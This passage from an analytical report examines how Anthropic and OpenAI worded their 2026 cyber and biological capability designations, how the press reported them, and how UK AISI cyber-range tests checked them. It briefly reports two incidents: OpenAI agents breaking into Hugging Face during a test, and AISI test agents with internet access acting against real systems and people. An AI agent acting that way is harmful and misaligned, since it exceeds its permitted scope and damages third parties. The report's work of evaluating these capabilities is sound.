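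The two halves of the Opus 5 statement also differ in strength. Treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities leaves open whether it has them, but declining to treat it as having CB-2 capabilities requires Anthropic to judge that it does not yet have them. Someone who reads "CB-1 but not CB-2" as one positive and one negative test result will overestimate how much Anthropic knows about whether the model has CB-1 capabilities.

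The new phrase may also be easier to misreport than "ASL-3", because "CB-1 capabilities" names an ability of the model, as OpenAI's "High capability" does.

Anthropic was more informative about Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. It wrote that it considered the model's uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons "to be limited", and added that it was uncertain. Unlike the phrase "treated as having CB-1 capabilities", this statement gives people a rough idea of how much help the company expects the model to give and makes clear that the estimate could be wrong.

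The status of these later models is no evidence of whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help a novice in May 2025, because they are different systems and Anthropic assessed them against a revised threshold. Even if a new trial proved that Opus 5 can guide a novice through making a known weapon, it would show only that Anthropic's models had acquired the capability by July 2026. Opus 4 could have had it fourteen months earlier, or one of the models released in between could have been the first.

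## Cyber designations in 2026 that outsiders could test

Questions about hacking get answers much faster than questions about biological weapons. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had a dangerous hacking capability, and 25 days later it announced that the model had it. By the end of the year, a British government institute had tested both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The results supported much of what the two companies had claimed, though less than some coverage implied.

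### Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. According to Quartz (2026), the company claimed that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, better than all but the most skilled human security researchers. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) relayed the more specific claim that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to selected partners to give the software industry time to prepare, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

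This was not a precautionary designation. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had the ability, so a test could prove the company wrong.

Some people suspected marketing anyway. Altman called the warning "fear-based marketing", though by September his own company was restricting access to Astra's hacking abilities. InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit thread in which people asked whether the discussion was hype and recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back in 2019. In *Mythos or mirage*, a post published by Airbus, Jowers (2026) urged security architects to "look past the marketing". Jowers's concern, however, was the practical burden of using such a model for defence, not that Anthropic had invented the danger.

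The warning was also unusual because Anthropic gave up sales of the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the 244-page model card was the company's first for a model it did not offer commercially. A company might still hope that scarcity would make its other products look impressive, and testing the model could not show whether the company had that motive.

### What the first outside test supported

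The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had early access to Mythos Preview. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explained that AISI's job was to find out whether the model was a real advance in hacking ability, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company's network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

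With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But one full completion is enough to show that a model can carry out the attack, so this test, unlike most of the biological tests of 2025, could establish a capability.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. That supports Anthropic's claim that the model could exploit weaknesses without human help. But the test range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI also did not check the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said the model had found in widely used software, or compare the model with the best human researchers.

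Some writers claimed more for the test than it covered. Willison (2026) wrote that it "backs up" Anthropic's claim that the model is exceptionally good at identifying vulnerabilities. AISI did see the model discover and exploit weaknesses, but on a network with a deliberately planted attack route. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* has "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but the word does not appear in AISI's post. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* was more exact because its headline includes the most important limit, that the networks are weakly defended.

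Others treated what AISI had not tested as grounds for doubt. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, called the model "much-hyped" and considered the question unsettled because AISI could not determine whether it could attack well-defended systems. Quinn described that limit accurately, but the story's summary also said the model struggled with "complex, real-world attack chains". AISI had used a simulation, and the model had done better on it than any earlier model. UC Today likewise invited readers to judge the publicity by the test, in a story headlined *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*

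AISI soon tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Today. That is too close to Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 to show which model was better. A critic could fairly say that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic had suggested, though a second model with the same ability hardly makes the first less dangerous. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower.

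AISI's forecasts had been too low. In November 2025 it estimated that AI models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If Anthropic had exaggerated how fast the danger was growing, AISI's measurements should have shown it.

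### How OpenAI's wording about Astra changed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a level above High, called Critical. A model reaches it in hacking if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

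OpenAI said in a post on cyber resilience, which cites test results from November 2025, that it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of preliminary tests and the views of experts. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The designation was precautionary, but someone who read only the post's title could think that OpenAI had already found the capabilities.

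The company's next statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), was harder to interpret. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined that Astra models may have" a critical level of capability. The word "determined" suggests that OpenAI had reached a finding, although "may" shows that it had not yet done so.

In the same post, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took about 20% as much computing power as running the work being monitored, an unusually specific figure for such precautions. It had also paused part of its training for two weeks. The designation was only one reason for these measures. OpenAI also attributed them partly to an incident that summer, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test.

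On 1 September, OpenAI replaced the earlier uncertainty with a finding about the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says "we now believe Astra meets" the Critical threshold, a conclusion the company reached through its investigation. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the company's first model "to reach" that level.

In its full *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI based the Critical level in cybersecurity on what it believed the model could do. In biology, it concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", and added that laboratory trials might change this. Yet when it summarised the results, it wrote that it had "determined that Astra reaches" the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology. A reporter who quoted that sentence would present the precaution in biology as a finding.

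### The evidence behind the finding

OpenAI's strongest evidence came from tests on real software. Its experts gave Astra the goal of compromising a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and developed working attacks. The first browser attack took 29 hours and worked on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. When OpenAI's staff asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, it did so in another 12 hours.

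Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can exploit known flaws, is less convincing because, as OpenAI acknowledged, the model might have learned about some of the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two flaws that nobody had known about.

These results are much closer to the definition of Critical than the 2025 tests of ChatGPT agent were to that of High. But the definition of Critical requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI described only two expert-led tests in detail. It also withheld the products' names because some users might not yet have installed fixes. Outsiders could not repeat those tests from what OpenAI published.

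Irregular, a security company that tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, provided some of the missing breadth. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in mobile devices. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target.

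The two sets of results may be compatible. OpenAI let Astra work for many hours with up to 64 subsidiary agents, and a system can be well protected without being "fully hardened" in Irregular's sense. There is good evidence that Astra could break into some well-protected software by itself. Whether that amounted to "many" critical systems was still OpenAI's judgement, so readers should conclude slightly less from the label than its definition states.

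### Whether the headlines marked the change

The trade press mostly did mention the uncertainty. Three August headlines included it: Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), SecurityBuzz's *OpenAI Can't Rule Out Astra Has Reached Critical Cyber Capability*, and Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026).

In September, reports rightly dropped the hedges. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) attributes the statement to the company in its first sentence, as does Rigsby's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*. The full headline of *Preparing for Impact* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, says that OpenAI "confirms" that Astra can find unknown flaws and write attacks. A similar headline about ChatGPT agent was wrong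 in 2025 because OpenAI had made no such finding.

Only one of these stories clearly describes both stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that OpenAI had slowed the release after determining that Astra "could reach" the threshold, and had since designated the model as reaching it. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had called the level a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* called it a "threat level". These last two stories confused capability with risk, as IBTimes UK had a year before.

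OpenAI's wording probably helped. In August 2026 the main news was that OpenAI could not rule something out, so a headline writer could not drop the doubt without changing the story. The doubt was much easier to drop in 2025, when the wording was "High capability". But most of these outlets specialise in technology or security, and their writers may simply understand hacking better than biology.

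### New designations in October and November

On 27 October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* that Terra, a cheap model available to all paying ChatGPT users, had also reached the Critical level, according to OpenAI. The company's example of a job for Terra was copying invoice details into accounting software. The level describes the model's ability, and Terra kept the protections built for Astra, but its release would baffle anyone who took "Critical" to mean "too dangerous to release". The label also becomes less useful as advertising when it no longer distinguishes the most expensive model.

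On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. In the Reuters report *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, Mehraj relayed OpenAI's statement that its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified them as high severity. According to the Romanian site Playtech, Mozilla's security bulletin credits OpenAI's researchers with several of the flaws it fixed. Mozilla, which has no stake in selling GPT-6 Cyber, thus confirmed part of the evidence.

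Mozilla can confirm that a flaw exists, but not how much of the work the model did without human help, which is part of the definition of Critical. Large totals also need checking. Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos* reports that OpenAI's automated system identified 2,308 possible problems in the core of the Linux operating system but could reproduce only 1,724, leaving about a quarter unconfirmed. Its headline nevertheless calls the model "so dangerous" that OpenAI gave it the maximum risk rating. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, wrote that the software's owners had patched all the vulnerabilities, whereas Mehraj reported only that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes.

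### The December test of Astra

AISI published a more demanding test on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off.

| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
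| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and GPT-6 Astra as Critical, and the test separated them completely. This is good evidence that the change of label reflected a real difference between the models. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI changed the label between o3 and ChatGPT agent with little sign of a change in ability.

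The test also comes close to the second way of reaching Critical, because the models received only a goal and had to work out the attack themselves. But a setup error let them start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, one set of protections was turned off for technical reasons, and few real companies have a network of this kind. The result doesn't show that Astra could complete an attack on a defended organisation from the outside.

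The National Cyber Security Centre advised on the range. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the centre's Peter Haigh warned that the results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He still urged companies to improve their defences.

Some of the coverage was imprecise, in ways that both overstated and understated the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* took its headline figure from the fastest run, though the story also gave the median of about 15 hours. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reported the setup error but described Zero Energy as "weakly defended", which was AISI's description of the earlier range. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the results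 showed the Astra models were far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, but the results AISI had reported for the Astra models and Mythos Preview came from different ranges.

### Why hacking is easier to check than biology

The main practical difference is that a tester can rerun a simulated network. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, according to Engadget, but could then reuse it for each new model. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so twelve would cost about $2,000 in model use. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, by contrast, needed 153 people and eight weeks.

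Cyber tests are also simpler to score, because a model either takes control of the network or doesn't, and every model can start from the same position. The biological trial tested models through novices, who differed in skill and effort and often failed for reasons unrelated to the advice they got. Researchers therefore needed many participants to detect even a large effect. Software companies can also confirm and repair a newly discovered flaw, whereas demonstrating a new way to make a pathogen could itself be dangerous.

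Hacking tests still carry risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a small number of test runs in which agents with internet access acted against real systems and people. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations and had resumed most of its testing by 1 October. It ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access. Outsiders also still depend on developers for versions of the models without safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot get.

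The advantage is greatest for claims about what a model can do alone. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold concerned how much a model helps a person, which is harder to measure in any field. As Help Net Security pointed out, AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. To do so, it would have to recruit people and compare their performance with and without a model, as the biologists did.
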